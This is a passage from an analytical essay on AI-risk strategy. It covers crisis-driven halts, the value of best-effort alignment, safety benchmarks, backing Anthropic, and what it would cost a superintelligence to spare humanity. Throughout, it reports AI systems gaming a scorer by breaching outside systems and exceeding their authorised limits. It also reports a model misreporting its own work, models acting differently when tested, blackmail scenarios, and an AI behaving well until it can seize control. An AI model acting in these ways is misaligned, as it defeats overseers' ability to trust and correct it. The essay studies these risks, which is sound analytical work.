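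On 3 December, the companies in the accord agreed to set up their safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is roughly what went wrong in July. They may well make a repeat less likely, but they do not limit how capable the models become.

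In Kingdon's terms, the problem was plain by September and several proposals were ready, but the administration did not want to slow down. The accord also shows how a policy window can close. Thayer praises it partly because it "staves off a complete stalling" of development while China continues. Legislators who think the companies have now accepted oversight also have less reason to pass a law. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, however, told The Indian Express that the incident could be a catalyst for legislation, and he supports mandatory reporting of such failures. Supporters of a law will get another opening when the new Congress meets.

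The incident injured nobody, so it is weak evidence of how a disaster would affect policy. Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote the hardwired pause proposal, told Nautilus that the options policymakers consider reasonable might change rapidly if cyberattacks crippled critical infrastructure.

### The November outages

For a few days in November it looked to some people as though this had happened. UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) give the sequence and the causes that each organisation named:

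| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | A software bug, extra traffic and reduced server capacity |
| 13 November | US air traffic communications | Data overload linked to a newly installed router |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase's banking services | An internal software bug |
| 17 November | Apple services | An unspecified internal update |
| 17 November | The National Security Agency's classified network | Scheduled maintenance |

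No published evidence shows that AI agents caused any of these failures. Microsoft said it had found no sign of a cyberattack or of AI interference. The transportation secretary said the aviation agency's new AI tool had played no part in the flight stoppage, but he admitted four days later that the root cause was still unclear. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, told the Los Angeles Times that a common agent behind all the failures seemed very unlikely but that he could not rule it out.

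AI may have contributed indirectly. Models now find software flaws so quickly that organisations rush to install many fixes at once, which can cause old systems to fail. Senator Mark Warner blamed the outages partly on this. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that bank and NSA sources told Congress the same, though its headline claims much more. This explanation fits poorly with Microsoft's account of a bug dating from July and a traffic problem.

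Before the outages were explained, some people bought generators and emergency supplies and conspiracy theories spread online, according to *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026). An advocate who had called the outages an AI attack would have had to retract the claim within days, and officials might have trusted them less the next time. The scare also did not make governments more willing to slow down. Trump and Xi met two days after the last outages and set no limit on building more capable systems.

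### How a crisis could fail to produce a halt

Pessimists cannot count on a clearer warning than the one in July. Cotra points out that the agents involved were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. A future group that did try could hide its actions much better. She is not sure that another warning this clear will come before it is too late, and she thinks AI companies might play down what they find. An AI planning a takeover would also have good reason to behave well until it was strong enough to succeed.

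A large disaster might still come from people misusing AI. In November the FBI warned that criminals and government-aligned hackers had been using an AI platform called ARTEX since August to attack organisations in finance, energy, healthcare and other sectors, according to the Los Angeles Times. If such an attack blacked out a city, the public would probably blame the attackers, and many politicians would then conclude that the defenders needed better AI. Scott Bessent already makes a similar argument about attacks using Chinese models.

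Even leaders who understood the danger might respond by racing. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what nuclear weapons could do. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms and tested its own bomb three years later. A government that sees AI as a source of overwhelming power may want it more after a frightening demonstration, especially if it believes a rival saw the same thing. Teaching officials how powerful AI could become is therefore risky unless they also learn why its builders might be unable to control it.

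People also get used to incidents. METR had documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions by May, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic and Meta reported smaller escapes after July. If each incident ends with an apology and better monitoring, the next may seem routine. But repeated incidents can also build support when a movement keeps people's attention on them. Germans had lived through the fallout from Chernobyl 25 years before Fukushima, which helps explain why they reacted so quickly to an accident in Japan.

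### Hoping for a crisis and preparing for one

These obstacles make the strategy unlikely to succeed, but preparation can still improve its chances substantially. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a clear warning in time, a 40% chance that leaders then blame AI development, and a 25% chance that Washington and Beijing both decide to stop. Together, these give a 5% chance that both governments will try. If the tools for a halt would work 20% of the time without preparation and 80% with it, preparation raises the overall chance of success from 1% to 4%. These numbers are invented, and preparation might also make leaders more likely to blame AI development and decide to stop.

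Hoping for a crisis does not improve these odds and can lower them. Someone who wants a disaster will be tempted to see one in events like the November outages, or to oppose safety measures that might prevent it. They would also be wishing harm on its victims for a political response that may never come, or that may be a race instead of a halt. A crisis large enough to change Trump's mind might also be too large for anyone to contain.

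Preparing for a crisis is compatible with trying to prevent one, since most of the work is the same. Mandatory incident reports, outside investigators and better monitoring would reduce the chance of a disaster and give governments evidence of danger before anyone was hurt. The same draft laws would be useful if Congress became willing to act for another reason, such as a change of president. Preparation is therefore consistent with Andrea Miotti's advice to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

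## Whether best-effort alignment work helps or gives false assurance

If no crisis brings a halt, companies will keep building more capable AI systems. Some people respond with best-effort alignment, which means trying to make those systems safer with existing methods, without expecting the methods to be enough. Critics think this could do harm, because a company will more readily launch an AI that looks safe than one that visibly misbehaves.

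### Why a pessimist might still do it

Nobody, including the pessimists, knows how hard alignment is. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked on early language models at OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that it was an open empirical question whether AIs would learn to deceive their developers despite simple countermeasures. He thought the existing arguments made deception plausible but could not justify putting its probability at 90% rather than 50%. Even 90% would leave some chance that ordinary methods are enough.

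The work also has a clear target, since the most capable systems today are language models, which developers often run as agents that plan and act by writing text. Researchers can state an agent's goals in plain language, have other models check its plans before it acts, and see what goes wrong. Nobody has shown that these techniques would work on a superintelligence, but they suit the kind of AI that companies are building.

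Whether companies adopt an alignment method depends partly on what researchers call its "alignment tax", the extra money, time or lost performance that safety requires. If the tax is low, companies may adopt the method without any law or treaty, which is a large advantage when governments have refused to act. A method that doubled the cost of training would probably go unused in a race, even if it worked very well.

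Many developers hope that better-behaved models might also do some of the later research. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* objects that an assistant able to solve hard problems in interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) would probably speed up the rest of the company's work at least as much. An aligned system is likely to be harder to build than an unaligned one, so safety work could still fall behind even if both kinds of work got equal help. A law that reserved part of each company's computing power for safety would weaken this objection.

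### What the methods can and cannot do

The best-known alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. RLHF removes a lot of bad behaviour that people can recognise, but it also rewards answers that look good and are not. It also cannot detect a model that behaves well in training because it is waiting for a better moment to misbehave.

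Researchers have proposed ways to strengthen human oversight of AI. AI assistants could help people judge work they could not assess alone, or two AIs could debate in front of a human judge. Researchers could also search for situations in which a model misbehaves and train it on those. Christiano thinks solving such tractable problems gives a good chance of aligning AI that is modestly more capable than humans, and that this AI could help solve the remaining problems. But if alignment is hard, the assistants may be misaligned too, and people may have no way to tell.

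Tests and monitoring reveal misbehaviour or limit the damage from it, but they do not change a model's goals. They are most useful while humans and weaker AIs can still understand what the monitored system is doing, and would be much less useful against a superintelligence.

### Soares: the plans miss the hard part

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks most of this work is worth doing, but that it does not address the problem he expects to kill everyone. His *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) describes a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities start to work far outside the situations it was trained on but its good behaviour does not. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to reproduce, but once they became clever enough they invented birth control. Much of what modern humans can do also came from culture and textbooks rather than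 genetic changes. If an AI gains abilities in a similar way, outside its training, developers will have no training step in which to correct it.

Soares went through other researchers' plans in imagined dialogues, and warned that he had probably misrepresented some of them. One plan was to train AIs to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. He replied that nobody knows how to keep a very capable AI aimed at anything, even something as simple as making diamonds, and that truth is much harder to specify than diamond.

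Another plan was to train a second system alongside the first to report what the first knows. Soares expected the reports to fail just when they were needed. He compared this to a brain scanner that decodes what monkeys see and is then used on a mathematician thinking about topology. If the second system did keep up with the first, developers would have to align that one too.

He was more favorable to interpretability. He thought it would solve the hard part only if the tools still worked on difficult concepts after the turn, the AI's design made it easy to aim at a chosen goal, and the tools gave researchers enough understanding to aim it. He doubted each of these conditions but still wanted more interpretability research, because it would help any better plan that emerged. He objected that the field spent too little time on the hard part, which he called "normally hard", and he predicted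 "death by problem not assailed". He would have thought the odds might be good if there had been a hundred fairly independent attempts on it.

The argument is difficult to test. Soares wrote that his view predicts little advance evidence beyond what people already had, so well-behaved language models neither count against it nor confirm it. The Hugging Face attack is a small example of what he has in mind, because the agents learned from one another how to beat the scorer without any change to their weights. Christiano replies that almost all of these difficulties begin after AI reaches human level, and that nobody knows how long after. If the gap is long, researchers could use roughly human-level AIs in the meantime.

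### Problems that leaders can see, and problems they cannot

Soares thinks the usual work is mostly aimed at the wrong target. Wei Dai argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that some of it may be harmful. Company leaders and policymakers can see and understand a "legible" problem, so they are unlikely to launch an AI until it is solved. They may launch despite an "illegible" problem because they don't notice or understand it. Solving legible problems therefore brings the launch forward and leaves less time to solve illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

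His examples of visible problems include a model that says it wants to wipe out humanity or helps terrorists build biological weapons, which no company wants to sell. His *Problems I've tried to legibilize* lists less visible ones, including AI systems coordinating so well that wealth and power end up concentrated, and AIs too poor at philosophy to avoid catastrophic mistakes once people rely on them. He also criticises MIRI for resting its public case mostly on misaligned AI taking over, because that case would collapse after an alignment breakthrough while the other dangers remained.

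Several readers doubted that visible problems stop anyone. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Dai answered that his argument applies to whichever problems do hold up a launch. This keeps his argument valid but makes the harm smaller, because there are fewer such problems.

Another reader thought that the best time to work on a dangerous problem may be when it has just become visible, because researchers can then run experiments on it. Work that fails in public can also give policymakers a better reason to go slowly, for example if attackers keep defeating every new defence against misuse. Solving some invisible problems may also require solving visible ones first. Dai attributes this last reply to Christiano, and asks whether there are even more obscure problems that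 would be safer to work on.

### Benchmarks that rise with capability

Leaders judge safety partly by test scores, and some scores go up without any safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on a dozen ordinary tests, such as mathematics and medical questions. It then measured how closely the models' capability ranking matched their rankings on safety benchmarks, where 100% means the two rankings are identical and 0% means they are unrelated.

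The correlation with capability was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a test of conversation that people had used to measure alignment, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so these "alignment" benchmarks tracked capability about as closely as capability tests do. This is not very surprising, since both benchmarks measure what users like, and users like clever models. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary progress as progress on safety. If a model becomes safer as it grows, the improvement is real, but its developer cannot credit it to safety research or assume that it extends to dangers the test did not measure.

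More recent work suggests that safety results depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models with valid results. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, ranked first of 18 at not completing harmful tasks, possibly because it was too weak to complete them. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4% of harmless records as harmless. R-Judge scores correlated strongly with general knowledge under one scoring rule (0.71) and hardly at all under another (0.16).

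Important dangers may also have no public benchmark. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared existing benchmarks with the risks that EU regulators care about and found none that tested the abilities most relevant to losing control of an AI. A company could therefore do well on every public test without learning anything about the danger that pessimists fear most.

### Whether alignment methods speed up the race

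Alignment methods also make products better. A model that does what users ask earns more money, which helps pay for the next model. Critics of RLHF often point to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. One critic told Christiano that ChatGPT had done about as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic gave RLHF most of the credit.

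Christiano disagreed, saying that other kinds of training would have worked nearly as well and that companies would have adopted RLHF sooner or later. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public had not realised how good language models already were. He guessed that his work had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He also objected to slowing AI by keeping it unhelpful, which he compared to opposing a better tax code so that people would hate taxes more. The longer people underestimated AI, the more abruptly he expected progress to speed up when they found out. He thought a slower build-up was safer, since most useful safety research would need systems close to the dangerous ones.

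Christiano was defending his own career, and he admitted that his numbers were guesses. He also conceded that the objection would be strong if this whole approach to alignment could not work, because most of the benefits would not be real. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how hard alignment is. Companies now have strong commercial reasons to improve these methods themselves, so an outside researcher who helps them probably speeds up AI development less than Christiano's team did. For the same reason, the researcher also adds less safety.

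### The calculation

Suppose that an AI would kill everyone if its developer launched it without any alignment work. Best-effort work helps if the lives it saves, in cases where it is enough, outnumber those it costs by leading to a launch that would otherwise have waited. Three quantities decide this:

- *c* is the chance that the work makes the AI safe.
- *d* is the chance that, without the work, visible problems would have delayed the launch.
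- *s* is the chance that such a delay would have lasted long enough for someone to find a real solution.

Assume, to be hard on the work, that it always removes the delay. Humanity then survives with probability *c* if people do the work and *d* × *s* if they do not, so the work helps if

c > d × s

The numbers below are invented, and the last column assumes eight billion people.

| Case | c | d | s | Survival with the work | Survival without it | Expected lives |
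| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate pessimist | 20% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 6% | 1.1 billion saved |
| Severe pessimist, no halt in prospect | 2% | 10% | 5% | 2% | 0.5% | 120 million saved |
| Severe pessimist, halt within reach | 2% | 30% | 50% | 2% | 15% | 1 billion lost |

The two severe pessimists agree about alignment and disagree only about politics. So even if the work will almost certainly fail, it is harmful only if there is also a real prospect of a long delay that it would spoil. If governments will not agree to a halt, *s* is probably small and the case for best-effort work is stronger, even for someone who thinks its chances are terrible. But the work may also make a later halt less likely, in which case a pessimist who is preparing for a warning shot should use a higher figure for *s*.

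The work rarely removes every delay, and in the last row its benefits and harms would roughly cancel out if it removed one delay in nine. The type of work therefore matters, because training a model to stop visibly misbehaving removes reasons to wait, while a test that exposes hidden deception adds them. A severe pessimist who hopes for a halt can still work on such tests.

The calculation treats every failure as equally bad, though an almost aligned AI could do something worse than kill everyone. It also counts a launch as safe if the AI itself is aligned, which Dai would dispute.

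### Whether safety results delay launches

Safety tests have delayed at least one major launch, that of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model exceeded its authorised limits and was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also better at finishing difficult tasks without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

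This supports Dai's assumption that visible problems can hold up a launch. OpenAI's next step also fits his worry. Zeff reports that the company will focus on making future models safer, and that it expects them to be even more capable. If the safety work succeeds, it will remove an obstacle to launching a stronger system.

Anthropic moved early training of its next model from November to January and shifted more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The law Amodei proposes would require a wait of at least 60 days.

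Amodei is against stopping altogether partly because he believes developers can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026). Encouraging alignment results thus support the case against a pause, at least at Anthropic, though nobody outside the company can tell how much his belief depends on those results.

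These delays are too short for solving a hard problem. Anthropic's will last about six weeks, and Mathur notes that only a few months often separate the leading American companies. On this evidence, *d* is clearly above zero, and *s* is very low unless governments extend a company's delay. There is no public example of a launch that worse safety results would have delayed, but companies have little reason to announce one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) confirms that companies and governments partly rely on safety tests when deciding on releases. It also warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so a good result may reassure people more than it should.

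### Whether the methods hold as models improve

Some newer models behave better. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model that finds it has apparently begun to misbehave will continue. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing about 94% of the time, and the much older Claude 3 Haiku about 58%. Release date predicted the results better than size did. The small Claude 4.5 Haiku did better than the larger but slightly older Claude 4.5 Sonnet, probably because its safety training was more recent. This is good evidence that best-effort work helps, because model size alone would not explain the improvement.

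Most of the same models pointed out the earlier misbehaviour less than 10% of the time, though Claude 4.5 Opus did so about 48% of the time. This behaviour has improved least, and an overseer who relies on an AI to report trouble needs it.

Other results suggest the opposite. Wang and colleagues found that models with more general knowledge tended to do worse in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone or leak secrets (a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models). They call this part of their study exploratory, and the models are now old. But GPT-6.1 Astra was also more capable but less honest, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after years of improvements in safety training.

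Current training can also be shallow. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites earlier studies in which ten harmful examples were enough to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards, and in which safety training often changed only the first few words of a model's answers. It also explains why nobody can project these trends with confidence. Most comparable studies cover only two to five model sizes or mix different families, many stop at 70 billion parameters, and they define safety differently. A pessimist and an optimist can therefore look at the same results and choose very different values for *c*, and no measurement yet exists that would show which of them is wrong.

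## Whether to back the most cautious developer or oppose them all

A pessimist who decides that alignment work is worth doing must also decide where to do it. Much of it needs access to the most capable models, which only a few companies have. Some people therefore back the company that seems most careful, by joining it, funding it or defending it in public. Others think that every frontier developer makes a catastrophe more likely, and that a careful one may do extra harm because people trust it. The two sides mostly argue about Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose.

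### The case for a careful competitor

If someone is going to build superintelligence, it matters who gets there first, because a company that worries about misalignment might use its lead to work on safety, while others would probably use it to get further ahead. Holden Karnofsky's playbook for reducing AI risk therefore includes a "successful-but-careful AI project". He thought a company with a lead of several months could use its first roughly human-level AIs to do alignment research, or to produce convincing evidence of danger if the research failed.

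Karnofsky did not think a cautious developer would speed up AI very much. He wrote that most of the people pushing AI forward hardly believe in the danger, so they would carry on whether or not worried people stayed out. But he also called backing such a company the trickiest item in his playbook and the most potentially harmful, because he knew of no fail-safe way to tell whether a company's leaders deserve trust. Leaders can always argue that they must move fast now so that they can do good later. Karnofsky disclosed a large conflict of interest: his wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

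Her brother Dario, the chief executive, relies less on winning. In his November essay, he wrote that he wants Anthropic to show that responsible practices are possible, so that competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to adopt them. He calls this a "race to the top" and distinguishes it from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few candidates mention it.

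The best evidence for this effect is the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules Anthropic introduced in September 2023 that required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) reports that 11 other companies have done so, and that laws in California, New York and the EU built on the idea. Anthropic does not deserve all the credit, since Karnofsky and METR had developed the idea and were promoting it themselves.

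### Why Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic in November 2025 despite a very bleak view of its work. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future in double digits and thought Anthropic might play an important part in that. He wrote that no developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The best plan he knew of was to get lucky, or to have weaker AIs solve alignment quickly under intense commercial pressure. He thought a wiser world would not let any of these companies try to build superintelligence.

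He joined mainly to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's model, Claude, should behave. He also expected to learn how alignment plans fare inside a real company. He argued that frontier developers can do some useful things better than outsiders, such as studying alignment on the newest models, giving governments credible evidence of danger and supporting the right regulation. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do them, and that the benefits outweighed its contribution to the race, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. He was wary of any argument that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business.

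Carlsmith did not think his decision depended on Anthropic being good for the world. A new employee normally strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, but some employees push it in a better direction. He knew people who seemed to him to be doing good at institutions he considered worse than Anthropic. He also disagreed with pessimists who want everyone to work on restraint. He argued that a halt would mostly buy time for safety research, so somebody has to be learning how to do that research.

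One reader replied that the post fully justified *not* working at Anthropic, and thought Carlsmith could achieve more as a lobbyist or diplomat working for an international treaty. Carlsmith supports global restraint and called it a clear solution in principle, but he and the reader disagree about how much to rely on achieving it.

### Why opponents would not back any of them

MIRI expects any company that builds superintelligence with present methods to lose control of it, so it sees little to gain from helping one company win. A simple comparison shows how much depends on this belief:

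benefit of backing = (increase in the careful company's chance of winning) × (extra chance of survival if it wins)

Eli Lifland estimates a 40% chance of survival if the leading company spends part of its lead on safety and a 25% chance if companies simply race. On those numbers, support that made the careful company 10 percentage points more likely to win would raise the chance of survival by 1.5 points. A severe pessimist might put the two chances at 2% and 1%, which would reduce the benefit to 0.1 points. If the support also shortened the time available for safety work, the harm could easily exceed that benefit.

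Amodei accepts that a leading company speeds up the whole field, and such a company also speeds up its own work. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data this autumn and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI. Karnofsky's claim that one more company makes little difference was easier to accept in 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller.

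Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence pushes its rivals to compete harder on building superintelligence as well as on safety. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, the race to the top still works for a company in second place, though less powerfully. Anthropic could therefore give up some of its lead without abandoning its theory.

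Opponents also worry that Anthropic's mistakes could become the safety field's mistakes because it already employs so many of the field's researchers, and that people with friends or hopes of a job there may hesitate to criticise it. Carlsmith conceded this and said he was "biting the bullet" on making it worse. Respected researchers can also make a company look more trustworthy than they believe it is, and he published his doubts partly for that reason. People who want a pause also complain that Amodei's opposition to one carries more weight because of his company's reputation for caution.

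### The pledge Anthropic dropped

A careful company is worth backing mainly if it stays careful when caution could lose it money. Anthropic did this on a small scale in February 2025, when members of its safety team warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Amodei was about to close a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, but he held back the release for almost a week of testing, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). The tests showed that the model was less capable than the team had feared. Amodei called the decision painful, though it delayed the release by only days.

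Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained a pledge that could have cost the company far more. It publicly committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed this pledge on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) explained that the policy had led it to build better safeguards but had not created agreement about the risks. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it cannot argue that the danger is low. Longer studies have not shown that the danger is high either, and better models appear before the studies finish. Meanwhile, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also thought that one company alone might be unable to provide the safeguards its most capable future models would need. Its chief science officer,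 Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was more enthusiastic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have required the company to protect its models from state-backed thieves. He thought it could do so in time only by pausing, potentially for years. He expected rivals to carry on, and he feared that without compelling evidence of danger a lone pause would look like a false alarm. He did not rule out a future lone pause as a warning, but did not want Anthropic committed to one. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company a reason not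 to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes a comment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky asked people to remember that he had been "right to call it empty", though one reader asked where he had said so beforehand. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told outsiders to treat the policy as an explicit commitment. But the policy had always contained an escape clause. The first version let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, and the second let it do so if a rival was about to reach the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards.

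METR's original proposal allowed such a clause on the condition that a company using it tell its employees, its board and governments that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic changed the policy before reaching a point where it might have had to say this.

Anthropic had already weakened a smaller promise. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth safety level, including early-warning tests, before training a model that needed the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without having defined the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The company said the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

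Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models. It kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, first disliked the change but came to prefer it to a pledge they had doubted Anthropic would keep. They still see a loss, because a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They do not expect the same effect from a report that admits an unacceptable risk while justifying a launch.

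They also point out that Anthropic's starting position has changed. Under the old policy, it began with strict future safeguards and could relax them if its rivals were lax. It now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anyone who backed Anthropic because they expected it to do better than its rivals under pressure has less reason to do so now.

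### What the training delay cost

Nine months later Anthropic slowed down, though no rule required it to. It had said in an update to the policy that it could still pause whenever it thought fit. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that postponing pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) from November to January helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The 14-day wait before a new model is allowed to help build its successors does not apply to safety work.

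Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in so close a race. The delay looks smaller compared with Anthropic's own acceleration. If the company is improving its models twice as fast as last year, it could lose six full weeks of progress and still make about 1.8 times last year's total. It will probably lose less than that, because other research can continue while pretraining waits.

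The 14-day rule would cause even less delay, adding at most eight weeks over four generations of models, compared with 8 to 12 months under the law Amodei proposes. Reuters sees the gap as a sign of investor pressure to release new models. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time.

Those investors now include the public. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after the largest initial public offering on record, which raised $81 billion. The shares fell below the offer price of $83 the week before Amodei announced the delay, then rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day he announced it. Investors may have had other reasons to buy. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic disclosed the same day that its unreleased models had helped develop a new algorithm related to an important type of encryption. Still, shareholders evidently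 did not see a six-week delay as a serious setback.

A much longer pause would test them harder. One reader of Carlsmith's post asked whether investors would replace Amodei if he tried it. The reader believed that, in late 2024, a Long-Term Benefit Trust controlled three of the five board seats, so investors could not remove him directly, but that a large enough majority of voting shareholders could change the trust's structure first. Public shareholders who bought in expecting rapid growth have reason to object to a long pause, whatever power the company's current rules give them.

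There is little sign that rivals followed. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, announced no matching delay. The company's leaders complained that they were making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories met comparable standards, and said their own September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals. Google said the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. These releases came before Amodei's announcement, so they did not defy it, but they show how quickly a rival can use any time a careful company gives up.

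So far, the race to the top has worked best for practices that companies can adopt without much sacrifice. Rivals copied Anthropic's published safety frameworks, and some copied its filters for questions about biological weapons. No rival has yet delayed its own work because Anthropic did so first.

### Positions in between

Some people support a cautious developer only conditionally. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race and switch to advocacy and public alignment research, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. His post does not list what would have to happen first, and a reader asked him about it. Amodei also does not say what evidence would make Anthropic stop.

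A supporter could set more specific conditions. Anthropic might have to extend the delay if its security is not ready in January, raise its 14-day wait towards the 60 days it recommends for everyone, and support a binding law even when the law would hurt its business. Writing these conditions down in advance helps because each change to the Responsible Scaling Policy had a plausible explanation, and someone who judges every change separately may never find the right moment to withdraw support.

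Others work inside a company and criticise it in public. Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, and that he can write freely about anything else if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He has said that he worries more about misalignment than the typical Anthropic leader or employee and might push harder for regulation. But he expects softer pressures on what he says, including confidential information, the opinions of colleagues and the value of his shares, and he plans to manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably. Formal limits can matter too. Anthropic used to have secret non-disparagement agreements, though it has since dropped them and no longer enforces the old ones.

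People who trust none of the companies can still support rules that bind all of them. Mowshowitz, for example, endorses much of Amodei's proposed law but rejects his strategy. Such rules would also remove Anthropic's main excuse, since a company would no longer fall behind its competitors by being careful. Williams and Freund think that Anthropic's own reasoning obliges it to campaign harder for them. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticised Amodei for wanting to begin with transparency laws when he expected powerful AI within one or two years. His November proposals go much further. AI Futures Project suggests that domestic rules may be a good place to start, though its own scenario puts an international deal first.

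Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, criticised Amodei's call for a legal speed limit. He argued that rules aimed only at frontier developers would let the largest companies write them and shut out competitors, according to Freedom Bunker. He also complained that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. This second objection is stronger against rules that rely on officials judging each company's safety case than against a simple limit on computing power or a fixed waiting period, which would leave officials and companies less room to bend the rules.

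## Whether a misaligned superintelligence would spare humanity because it costs little

If developers race ahead and a misaligned superintelligence takes control, many alignment pessimists expect it to kill everyone. Some people who also fear a takeover doubt this, because a superintelligence could use the resources of the solar system and later of many galaxies, and keeping humans alive would take almost none of them. Even a faint concern for humans, or a small reward from someone else who cares about them, might then be enough reason to spare them.

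### What it would cost

The usual example is sunlight. An AI trying to collect as much energy as possible could surround the Sun with solar collectors, forming a Dyson shell, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A complete shell inside Earth's orbit would block the planet's daylight, so the AI would have to leave a gap to spare Earth.

Earth has a radius R of about 6.4 million metres and orbits at a distance d of about 150 billion metres. Its share of the Sun's light is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere at that distance:

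πR² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. To give up no more than that, the AI would have to keep moving its collectors so that the gap followed Earth. A fixed gap would have to cover the whole ring that Earth travels round in a year, a strip 2R wide and 2πd long:

(2R × 2πd) / 4πd² = R / d ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵

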